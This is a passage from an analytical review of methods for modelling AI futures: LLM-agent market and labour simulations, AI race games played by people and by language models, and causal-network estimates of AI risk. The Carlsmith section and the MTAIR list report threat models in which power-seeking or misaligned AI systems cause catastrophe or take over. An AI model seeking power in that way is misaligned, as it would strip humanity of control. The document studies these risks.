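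Zhang and Zhang consider the ranking of the policies and the relative changes reliable. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the number of users and the number of runs. But they did not vary how much harm AI companies do to outsiders or how heavily the welfare score counts it. This assumption matters most, because a tax on the harm can't achieve much if the harm is small.

The percentages are weaker still, because the welfare score has no natural zero. Adding 40,000 points to every score would halve the package's improvement, from 13.2% to 6.6%, without changing anything in the market. The innovation index barely moved under any policy, which Zhang and Zhang take as evidence against the fear that regulation stifles innovation. This result could equally mean that their policies have little effect on innovation because of how the model is built.

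The simulation supports only the claim that if AI companies impose large costs on outsiders, taxing those costs helps more than subsidising openness. Most economists would have agreed with this before seeing the simulation. A better-tested model might add something about the speed or size of the effect, but this kind of work is at an early stage. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) proposes a simulated market where users can switch between competing AI agents, and describes the use of ideas such as market dominance and entry in this area as largely unexplored.

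### Firms that can insure against AI failures

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) ask whether firms would adopt AI faster if they could insure against its mistakes. Their simulation has 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop insurer for firms that the private insurers reject. It covers 300 days in 100 rounds. A firm can sign up with a vendor, renew or abandon its contract, and buy insurance. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, makes these decisions for every firm.

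To decide whether a firm adopts AI, the language model receives offers from three vendors and a description of the firm, including its cash, risk tolerance, past losses and how many of its contacts already use AI. It answers yes or no and gives a score between 0 and 1, a vendor, a contract length and a reason. The program accepts a "yes" only if the score is at least 0.026 above a threshold, which it calculates with a long formula and shows to the model in advance. The model therefore has much less freedom than the phrase "generative agent" suggests, although it also negotiates prices with vendors and insurers within set limits.

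The AI failures are based partly on real tests, in which Yuan and colleagues had an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as updating records and clearing out old files. A program checked the results and found incidents in 8.5% of the tasks. The cost of each incident is an assumption, starting at $300 for an incomplete task and $12,000 for destroyed files. Yuan and colleagues then apply several multipliers to these amounts, one of which can make a bad loss about nine times larger.

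Yuan and colleagues ran three pairs of simulations. In each pair, both runs had the same firms and the same AI failures, but firms could buy insurance in only one. The researchers also ran three more simulations with insurance in which fixed formulas replaced the language model.

| Average of three runs | Language model, no insurance | Language model, insurance | Fixed rules, insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
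| Firms using AI at the end | 75.0% | 84.4% | 75.8% |
| Firms insured at the end | 0% | 82.1% | 41.4% |
| Bankruptcies | 4.33 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

When the language model made the decisions, insurance mainly led to earlier adoption. The gap in adoption averaged 26 to 30 percentage points over the 300 days but was only 9.4 points at the end. With only three pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the final gap is roughly 0 to 19 points. Fourteen more pairs, each with one assumption changed, all showed a gap in the same direction, between 4 and 13 points.

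The last column shows that firms following fixed rules bought half as much insurance as language-model firms, and went bankrupt about as often as language-model firms that had none. The benefits of insurance may therefore depend on how readily Qwen3-8B buys it. The fixed-rule firms were simulated only in the market with insurance, so the comparison does not show whether insurance helped them at all. It also does not show which version is closer to real firms, because Yuan and colleagues fitted neither to actual insurance purchases. They set the cutoff in the fixed rule so that those firms would buy some insurance.

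Some of the faster adoption is also built into the model. A firm becomes more willing to adopt AI as its contacts adopt it, but without insurance the threshold formula counts their adoption at only 80% of its value. This discount shrinks once insurance is available. Some of the validation tests are similarly circular. One confirms that firms consider three of the four vendors, but the program never shows them more than three. Other tests are more informative. Large firms and digital industries led in AI use, as European statistics would suggest, though this checks only their ranking, not their levels of use.

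Yuan and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. AI failures are the same with and without insurance, so insured firms never become careless. Insurers pay valid claims immediately, before the program checks whether a firm is bankrupt. No fault hits all of a vendor's customers at once. This last simplification seems the most serious, because thousands of firms may rely on the same underlying AI model, and an insurer that can handle scattered claims may not survive if they all arrive on the same day.

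### Workers who respond to AI

*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,000 Chinese workers as agents, each with an age, an occupation, a wage and a level of exposure to AI. In each of five simulated years, the language model GLM-4-Flash reads a short description of each worker and replies with a one-word decision. Someone with a job can upgrade their skills, migrate to another occupation, resist (stay put) or exit. Fixed rules then determine the consequences. For example, a successful upgrade raises pay by 21%, and a failed one costs 5% of a year's wages.

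Hu and colleagues calibrated the starting population to official statistics, and its average wages in each occupation are within 5% of the real figures. But the calibration did not test whether simulated wages change over time as real ones do, and those changes are what the study is about.

In the main run, the average wage of the top tenth of workers rose from 5.3 to 7.7 times that of the bottom tenth. With three other language models, the final ratio was between 8.8 and 9.8. Hu and colleagues then ran the simulation 30 times with and without AI shocks, and compared the language model's decisions with random ones.

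| Wage ratio after five years | With AI shocks | Without AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model decides | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Random decisions | 5.7 | 5.8 |

AI does not widen the gap when workers choose at random. When the language model chooses, the gap widens a good deal even without AI, and AI widens it further. The table therefore supports the claim that AI widens the gap if workers respond to it as these language models do. This claim is narrower than the main finding, which Hu and colleagues say the table supports.

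A language model's response depends on its prompt. Simulated workers in highly exposed jobs are told that AI is rapidly replacing them, that people around them keep getting laid off and that they feel anxious every day. In a rule-based model, this assumption would be a number, and a critic could change it from 0.5 to 0.3 to see the effect. An assumption written in prose is harder to test, because nobody knows in advance what a milder wording would do and there is no obvious range of wordings to try.

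Conventional parameters can also be flawed. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could put 54% of Chinese jobs at risk over the coming decades. They turn this into a rule that workers in highly exposed jobs have a 54% chance of leaving their occupation or their job, apparently every year. In the simulation, the number of people in highly exposed jobs falls from 180 to 1. The rule is enough to explain most of this fall, because if 46% stay each year, only about four of the 180 are left after five years. The model also has no employers, so the number of managers can grow from 97 to 139 without any company creating the posts.

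The study also tests a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers who earn less than 80,000 yuan a year. With the subsidy, attempts to upgrade skills rose from 3,289 to 3,836, and successful ones from 1,673 to 1,807. From the third year on, the wage ratio was lower than without the subsidy, but the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of overall inequality, did not clearly fall. At least 93% of eligible workers took part every year, which looks very optimistic for a training scheme. Hu and colleagues fairly describe their results as "mechanism-based evidence rather than validated forecasts".

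### People as the agents

Another way to avoid writing decision rules is to have people play the parts. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a role-play game about the future of AI in which typically four teams each run a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. The creators also built an online version but found the board game more instructive.

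In agent-based modeling terms, the game is the environment and the players replace the decision rules. One advantage is that players can propose deals or break promises in ways the designers never thought of, whereas a simulated company can only choose from its list of options. Players also have to explain themselves to each other, so an observer learns something about why a race started.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, draw on 43 games that they and other facilitators oversaw over four years. An independent party questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had learned. Several patterns came up repeatedly:

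- A few players had most of the power to steer AI, partly because the leading models need so much computing power.
- Governments and the public were still dealing with the last generation of AI when the next one arrived.
- Races were destabilising, and they tended to end with several winners, in blocs along national lines, instead of one.
- Disruptions to supply chains slowed AI down without stopping it, and created instability of their own.

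The 43 games are too few to turn these patterns into precise probabilities, even if we treat them as a random sample. Suppose that 22 of them had ended in a conflict between the blocs (an invented number). The estimated probability of conflict would be 51%, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Rare events are harder to estimate. If a catastrophe never happened in 43 games, its probability per game could still be as high as 7%.

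Those margins also greatly understate the uncertainty, because the games are not a random sample. The same few people ran them, with similar rules, for participants who had agreed to spend an afternoon on the future of AI. The earliest games took place two years before ChatGPT came out, so later games started from a different situation. Players risk nothing by starting a war shortly before the game ends. The patterns also come from what the facilitators remember, not from a count of how each game ended. Running thousands more games would only establish how people play Intelligence Rising, not how governments and companies would act.

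*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes open-ended war games in which people play alongside or against personas run by a language model. The personas make it easier to fill every role, but the results then depend on how the model behaves as well as how the people do.

### Labs and countries played by language models

A small open-source simulation of the race to AGI has no human players. Language models play four companies that compete for computing power, money and influence. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which a company can take up to two actions from a list of seven, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or undermining a rival. It can also send the other companies short messages.

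The simulation also includes the United States and China, but no language model plays them. Each has a stock of computing power and scores for qualities such as openness and appetite for risk. A jury of three language models adjusts these scores every year. Other juries check whether the companies' moves are allowed and rate how well each participant behaved.

The developers ran a few dozen games, each covering three years. A breakthrough in AI safety pushed the companies towards openness, and a partial nationalisation of computing power pushed them towards hoarding resources. The companies could always message each other, and games in which they did scored higher for general prosperity. However, the companies always told the truth about their actions, which made their messages much more useful than those between real rivals.

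The scoring affected the results at least as much as the players did. The companies pursued computing power when the developers gave more weight to resources, and held back when good behaviour counted for more. The juries are also made up of language models (Claude, GPT and Gemini), so three of the four companies are run by a model related to one of the jurors. Claude's company improved the most in these games, which may reflect good play or simply what language models tend to rate highly.

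The developers call their work a proof of concept and do not draw firm conclusions from it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to study international relations, likewise says it does not aim to show that the models behave like human leaders or states. It also cites earlier war games in which language models often escalated conflicts and behavior varied widely between models. Changing the language model could therefore change the outcome of a simulated decade from peace to war, even with the same countries and rules.

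### What could happen and how likely it is

A single run is enough to show that something could happen under a given set of rules. If a simulated insurance market collapses once, the modeller can trace the cause through the claims, and it doesn't matter much whether the run was typical. A single role-play game can also be useful. A company that discovers in an afternoon that it has no plan for a stolen model has learned something useful, however unlikely the theft is.

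The share of runs in which an outcome occurs estimates its probability only if the rules are right, or if the modeller tries many sets of rules and weights each by how plausible it is. The insurance study has two sets of rules, one of which leaves 82% of firms insured and the other 41%. Someone who thought them equally plausible would forecast 62%, and someone who trusted the language model more would forecast a higher figure. Running the simulation more times doesn't help choose the weights, which have to come from data on real firms or from somebody's judgement.

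Exploration can still suggest what to include in a forecast. If many players of Intelligence Rising are unprepared for a break in the chip supply, a forecaster can add that event to a causal network, but has to get its probability from another source.

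## Do simulated developers behave as people do?

The race game assumes that developers copy whoever earns more, and the simulation of Chinese wages assumes that a language model reacts to AI much as a worker would. Researchers can test both assumptions on people, and have now done so for the race game. In an experiment published in July 2026, several hundred paid volunteers played a short version of the game. They took risks just as often when the maximum danger was 90% as when it was 60%, which the theory did not predict. In a follow-up reported in August, seven language models played the game, and none played as the volunteers had.

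### Checking the code, the rules and the output

In *Methods That Support the Validation of Agent-Based Models*, Collins, Koehler and Lynch (2024) review nine methods and note that no approach is universally accepted. Validation mostly consists of checking the model's code, decision rules and output.

Verification means checking that a program does what its author intended. *Verification & Validation of Agent Based Simulations* (Niazi, Hussain and Kolberg, 2017) describes it as basically debugging. The race game is unusually easy to debug because algebra gives some of the answers in advance. In the short race, two safe developers should each earn 51 per round (50 from the prize and 1 from income), so a program that reports 40 has a bug. Most simulations have no such formula. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that researchers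 who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost never succeeded, and that some published findings turned out to be software bugs.

Correct code can still produce misleading results. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish errors from artefacts, which are results caused by a detail the modeller thought unimportant. In the epidemic model on a grid, everyone's state updates at once. If the program instead updated people one at a time, row by row, an infection could cross the whole grid in a single step, and the modeller might mistake this for a finding about the disease. One protection is "docking", which means comparing two separately built models of the same thing.

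The decision rules are harder to check because doing so requires data on individual decisions. Modellers can use company records, interviews, experiments or role-playing games, which Collins and colleagues include among their nine methods. Often none of these exists. Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta point out in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (2007) that without observations of individual agents, a modeller has only aggregate time series, such as total output or average prices.

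The weakest test of a simulation's output is face validity, meaning that experts look at the simulation and find it plausible. A stronger test is to give the model the inputs that the real system received and see whether it produces the same results.

### Why matching past totals is weak evidence

Different rules can produce the same totals, a problem known as equifinality. Suppose a regulator learns that developers work unsafely 58% of the time, and three modellers each write a rule that reproduces this figure exactly. The regulator then forces one developer in every competing pair to work safely and wants to know what the other will do over a nine-round race.

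| Rule for each developer | Unsafe work before the policy | Unsafe work by the unregulated rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses unsafe with probability 58% in every round | 58% | 58% |
| Is always unsafe (58% of developers) or always safe (42%) | 58% | 58% |
| Opens unsafely with probability 58%, then copies the rival's last move | 58% | 6% |

All three models fit the past perfectly, but only one predicts that the policy will nearly eliminate unsafe work. To choose among the models, the regulator would need the histories of individual developers or a small trial of the policy, since more data on the total would not help.

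An agent-based model that reproduces a known pattern shows only that its rules are sufficient to produce it. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which neighbourhoods segregate because individuals have preferences about who lives next door. Real segregation also has other causes, such as discriminatory lending, but the model produces segregation without them. Inverse generative social science, one of the methods that Collins and colleagues review, addresses this problem by having a computer search for rules that generate a given pattern. If the search finds five sets of rules, the modeller at least knows of five rival explanations.

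A model is more trustworthy if it can forecast data that nobody used to build it. The best-known example is a model of the Austrian economy that Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published in 2023. They set up its firms and households using national accounts, business records and census data, and its forecasts of growth and inflation were competitive with those of standard economic models. Very few agent-based models have managed this. It was possible because statistical offices measure the starting state of an economy in great detail and publish new figures every quarter, which soon reveal a model's errors. AI forecasters lack such data. Nobody publishes quarterly figures on how much safety work AI labs skip, and a race to transformative AI would provide only one final outcome to check a model against.

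### A race with human players

The next best option is to test the rules directly. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 340 of them finished. Each played one race against a stranger, both acting as technology companies. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, worth 1 step, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. They could see each other's previous move, earnings and position. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds.

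The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. As in the original game, the chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. For a winner who had always been unsafe, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The payoffs differ from those of the original race game in ways that matter. Income per round is the same, but the prize is 100 instead of 10,000, so income counts for more. Unsafe players do not finish any sooner. And the loser faces no risk at all, however recklessly they played. These are the average earnings in points over nine rounds:

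| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two players who are always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Each of two players who are always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once the maximum risk exceeds 13%, compared with 33% in the original short race. At a maximum risk of 90%, the result is ruinous if both players are unsafe.

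### The risk level made little difference

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But from the second round on, players in both groups chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The experiment would have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one.

A second registered prediction also failed. Before the race, everyone chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafely.

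The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. Players in this group were unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two. However, the groups played at different times and differed in nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players in the 10% group, 43% in the 90% group and 23% in the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and the influence that paired players have on each other.

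### Rivals, first moves and falling behind

With their main predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Such exploratory findings need a new experiment to confirm them, because anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some pattern by chance.

The strongest pattern is that players responded to their rivals. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time did so about 70% of the time after the rival chose unsafe. The size of this effect is uncertain. In the registered version of the analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the coefficient drops from about 0.6 to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance. But the effect is probably real, because the computer matched players at random, and two strangers have little reason to behave alike unless they react to each other.

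People whose first move was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to play unsafely later, although this link weakens when the analysis includes the rival's behaviour.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is the weakest of the three. After a round in which both players were safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, a result that is barely statistically significant. After a round in which both were unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were further ahead were slightly *more* likely to be unsafe again. A simpler analysis that pools all situations also finds no sign that being behind makes people act less safely. The evidence is not yet strong enough for policymakers worried about laggards cutting corners to rely on.

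The experiment also does not test the original model's central rule, imitation between races. Each volunteer played a single race and never saw how other pairs did, so they had no one to copy except their rival.

### The theory predicted a switch that people did not make

Fernández Domingos and Han built a new version of the imitation model for this game to compare theory with behaviour. It adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. The model predicts an abrupt switch when imitation is strong, and *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the figures.

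| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People, from the second round on | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

The switch happens partly because losers, oddly, face no risk of a setback. A conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one loses half a step in the first round, copies its rival's unsafe moves from then on, and never catches up. It therefore collects the income from unsafe work without the risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, losing in this way earns more than winning. Few people would work this out in a 20-minute study, and this exemption has no obvious counterpart in the AI industry, where a company that comes second can still have a disaster.

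The model can fit the human data better if imitation is much weaker. In the strong version, a player has a 98% chance of copying someone who earns 2 points more. In the version that fits best, a player has a 62% chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more, and often switches strategy at random. This version reproduces the drop in unsafe play between the 10% group and the others. But if players ignored payoffs, the four strategies would be equally common and players would be unsafe 50% of the time, which is already close to what people did. The good fit therefore mostly reflects noise in the volunteers' choices, and is weak evidence that they decided by imitation.

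### Seven language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* had language models play the game against copies of themselves, with 60 players per model. The seven models were GPT-5-nano, released in August 2025, and six later ones: GPT-5.4-nano, three small Gemini models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All seven now have successors.

Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Sonnet 5 at 22%, Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. They also reacted to risk in quite different ways. These are the shares of unsafe choices over the whole race, to the nearest percentage point, for the five models with published figures at each level:

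| Model | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its average of 33% unsafe rounds implies that it was nearly always safe at 60% too. This is the pattern that earns a pair the most money, and people behaved very differently.

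GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but similar averages can come from different sequences of moves. The researchers ran a clustering program on all the races, and it found eleven groups with similar sequences. Human players appeared in all eleven. All of Opus 5's races fell into two of the groups, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none.

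This comparison is unfair in one respect, because sixty runs of one model with one prompt resemble sixty races by the same person and so naturally vary less than 340 different people. Giving each simulated player a personality is the obvious remedy. When the researchers did this, moving from the most cautious to the most daring description raised unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured attitude to risk made almost no difference, so the personalities added a kind of variety that the human data don't show.

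A modeller could also mix the models. A population of 59% Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 41% GPT-5-nano would almost exactly match the human average of 56%. But this would be a clear example of equifinality, in which different mechanisms produce the same result, so the modeller would have no reason to trust the population's response to a new policy.

### Does the model understand the game?

A language model can return a valid move even if it would answer questions about the game incorrectly. *Humans Are More Diverse* therefore includes an audit of 685 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, gave to test questions about the game.

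| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen's explanation of the rules suggested that it understood the game, but its moves depended on the story used to describe the game, which should make no difference. When the game was described as a technology race, Qwen never chose the unsafe option at any level of risk, but with other stories and identical rules it did so up to a third of the time.

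The researchers ran this audit only on Qwen, not on the seven models in the main comparison. Newer and larger models very probably keep track of a nine-round game much better, so the scores don't show what a 2026 model can do, but they are a good reason to run the same test before interpreting any model's behaviour. The insurance study described earlier used Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, in a far more complicated world.

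Changing the language model can change the conclusion even in a much simpler game. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both from 2024, play an AI developer, a regulator and a user. In some games, the user could see the regulator's reputation before deciding whether to trust the AI. In single-round games, this information led to trust, strict regulation and safe development when GPT-4o played all three parts, but to low trust when Mistral Large did. Neither model reliably matched the predictions of game theory. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have drawn on training data about real regulators and AI companies. If so, its choices came partly from that data rather than from the incentives the researchers were trying to study.

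### The dispute over generative agents

Larooij and Törnberg think that language models make the old problem of validating simulations worse. They reviewed 35 studies that simulate social behaviour with generative agents. Of these, 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the simulation seemed believable, and some asked a language model to judge the output of a language model. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which the reviewers count as progress, but many of these comparisons didn't test what the simulation was meant to show. For example, checking whether agents' posts read like real posts does little to validate a simulation of how an algorithm spreads rumours.

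They also warn of leakage. Language models are trained on the social science literature, so a simulation that produces a well-known effect may only be repeating what was in the training data. This is a serious problem for simulations of AI races in particular, since the training data presumably includes many articles about AI companies racing each other.

*Too Human to Model* (2025) goes further, arguing that generative agents would be a poor choice even if they behaved realistically, because a model is supposed to simplify, and nobody can trace an outcome back to its cause through thousands of lifelike conversations. It still supports using them for purposes such as role-play. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists language models' tendency to give the most probable answer as one obstacle to social simulation, which fits the narrow range of behaviour in the race game.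 *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for simulations to be audited for robustness before anyone bases scientific claims on them.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best defence. It appeared before the final version of Larooij and Törnberg's review and answers the critics in general. Anthis and colleagues cite some impressive results. In the largest test they found, covering 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Another team interviewed 1,052 people and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced those answers two weeks later.

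Anthis and colleagues accept that current simulations are too uniform. In one game they describe, players pick a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for choosing exactly one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always picked 19 or 20, while the median human choice was 17. Anthis and colleagues think researchers could fix this by giving the model much richer information about each person, or by asking it to predict behaviour as an expert would instead of playing a part. They also suspect that training a model to be a pleasant assistant makes it unrealistically agreeable, which would be a problem when simulating a ruthless chief executive.

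The two sides disagree less about today's simulations than their papers' titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend them for pilot studies and exploration, and would leave wider use for later. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which researchers use simulated people to decide which hypotheses are worth testing on real ones. The two sides mainly disagree about whether better models and prompts will solve the problem. In familiar settings, such as American survey experiments, the defenders have the better evidence. But they list generalisation to unfamiliar settings as an unsolved challenge, and a boardroom deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system is a very unfamiliar setting.

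### Volunteers, boards and governments

The human data have the same weakness. The volunteers in the race experiment were 28 years old on average, and 44% were South African. They received £2 for taking part plus a bonus of up to £5, and a setback typically cost the winner a little over £2. There is little reason to think a company's directors would treat a 90% chance of ruin as casually as these players did.

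A board also decides as a group, takes advice from lawyers and engineers, and answers to investors. It can talk to its rivals, sign agreements with them and remember what they did last year, all of which the experiment ruled out. These differences should mostly make companies more careful. But people who run AI labs chose to enter the race, and may be more competitive or more confident of winning than the average person on Prolific. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger. It provides even weaker evidence about governments, which had no part in the game, and none about risks to bystanders, because a setback harmed only the player who suffered it.

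The figure of 56% is therefore useless as an estimate of how often AI labs cut corners. Players' tendency to answer a rival's unsafe move with one of their own is more likely to hold for AI labs. As Fernández Domingos and Han note, it agrees with many earlier experiments on repeated games. Companies also have a clear motive for it. It would be a reasonable rule for a simulated developer, provided that the modeller tries a wide range of strengths for the tendency.

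*This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that some researchers hope language models can stand in for elites, who rarely agree to be research subjects. But a simulated director needs to be checked against real directors, and if those data existed, there would be less need for the simulation. Public records may be a better source of evidence. AI companies announce when they release a model and often publish an account of the safety tests they ran, so a researcher could check whether testing gets shorter after a rival's launch. There would be only a few dozen cases, and a company can hide a rushed test, but the evidence would come from the people being simulated.

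## How do causal networks represent routes to transformative AI and its risks?

The simplest causal network is a chain, in which each event makes the next one possible and the last is the outcome of interest. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used a chain of six premises to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI by 2070. Other researchers have since built larger networks around his argument, added other experts' opinions to it, and used it to test software that turns written arguments into networks.

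### Six premises in a row

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if all earlier premises are true | Running product |
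|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
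| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts little weight on the exact result. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic values for every premise to 40% with pessimistic ones, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%. His probability for premise 1 is probably the most outdated, since it dates from before ChatGPT. Raising it to 95% and keeping the others the same gives a result of 7.5%.

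The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even when there is no strong incentive to. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### A common cause behind two premises

The 40% for premise 5 is the probability of losing power given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. People's failure to prevent that damage is evidence about how well they would handle the next disaster.

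Suppose that governments and companies coordinate either well or badly, with equal probability, and that this affects premises 4 and 5. I.e. coordination is a common cause of both. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Carlsmith's:

| | Good coordination | Poor coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 4 | 40% | 90% |
| Premise 5, if premise 4 is true | 13% | 52% |

Premise 4 has an average probability of 65%. If it comes true, the chance that coordination is poor rises from 50% to 69%. Premise 5 has a probability of 13% under good coordination and 52% under poor coordination, so weighting these by 31% and 69% gives 40%. A simple average would give 32.5% and reduce the final risk from 5.1% to 4.2%.

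Adding coordination as a separate variable, with arrows to both premises, turns the chain into a network. The total risk is still 5.1%, but the network also shows that it would fall to 1.0% if someone made coordination good and rise to 9.2% if someone made it poor. The six original numbers are not enough to calculate these effects. Jackson and colleagues see the same advantage in modelling cyberattacks, where later stages depend on earlier ones but simpler risk models often treat them as nearly independent.

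### Do long chains make a risk look small?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this kind of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. If you split an event into enough stages and give each a moderate probability, you can make almost anything look unlikely. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's six-stage case against Donald Trump winning the Republican nomination, which Trump then won. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of the race, instead of imagining what he would believe after watching Trump get through the earlier ones. He adds that even people who know about this problem find it hard to update far enough on something hypothetical.

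Small errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. If every factor is 10% too low, a product of three factors is 27% too low and a product of six is 47% too low. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger, and also that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that each extra premise lowers the final estimate.

He replies that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen for the claim to come true. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that humanity will be fine, and the results matched. He acknowledges that this is a weak test, since he supplied all the numbers himself and tried to keep them consistent.

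Yudkowsky, quoted in *The multiple stage fallacy*, advises avoiding this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so any error comes from the inputs or from routes the argument leaves out. Some events need many things to happen first, and a forecaster who goes straight to the final number can easily forget one.

Splitting an event into separate routes can also bias the estimate of its probability upwards, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who lists six independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% probability ends up with a total risk of 47%. If the right probability for each is 5%, the total is only 26%.

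A deeper disagreement is about which outcome needs explaining. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how a catastrophe might happen rather than how humanity would reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The AI researcher Nate Soares similarly thinks that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Soares's framing is natural if disaster is the default, while Carlsmith's is natural if society tends to notice problems and muddle through. Changing the number of premises doesn't settle which of these conditions is true.

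### A map of the whole debate

The MTAIR project tried to put disagreements like this on a single diagram. It built on a map that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019 of the main "cruxes", the questions on which people's views about AI risk turn. According to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the team extended the map by reviewing the literature and consulting experts. The main modules cover:

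- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about machines
- paths to high-level machine intelligence, a likely forerunner of transformative AI, and how soon hardware and algorithms could make it possible
- takeoff, meaning how fast AI improves after that and whether it improves itself
- learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own
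- the effect of different kinds of safety research
- ways to fail, from a sudden takeover by a misaligned system to a gradual loss of control

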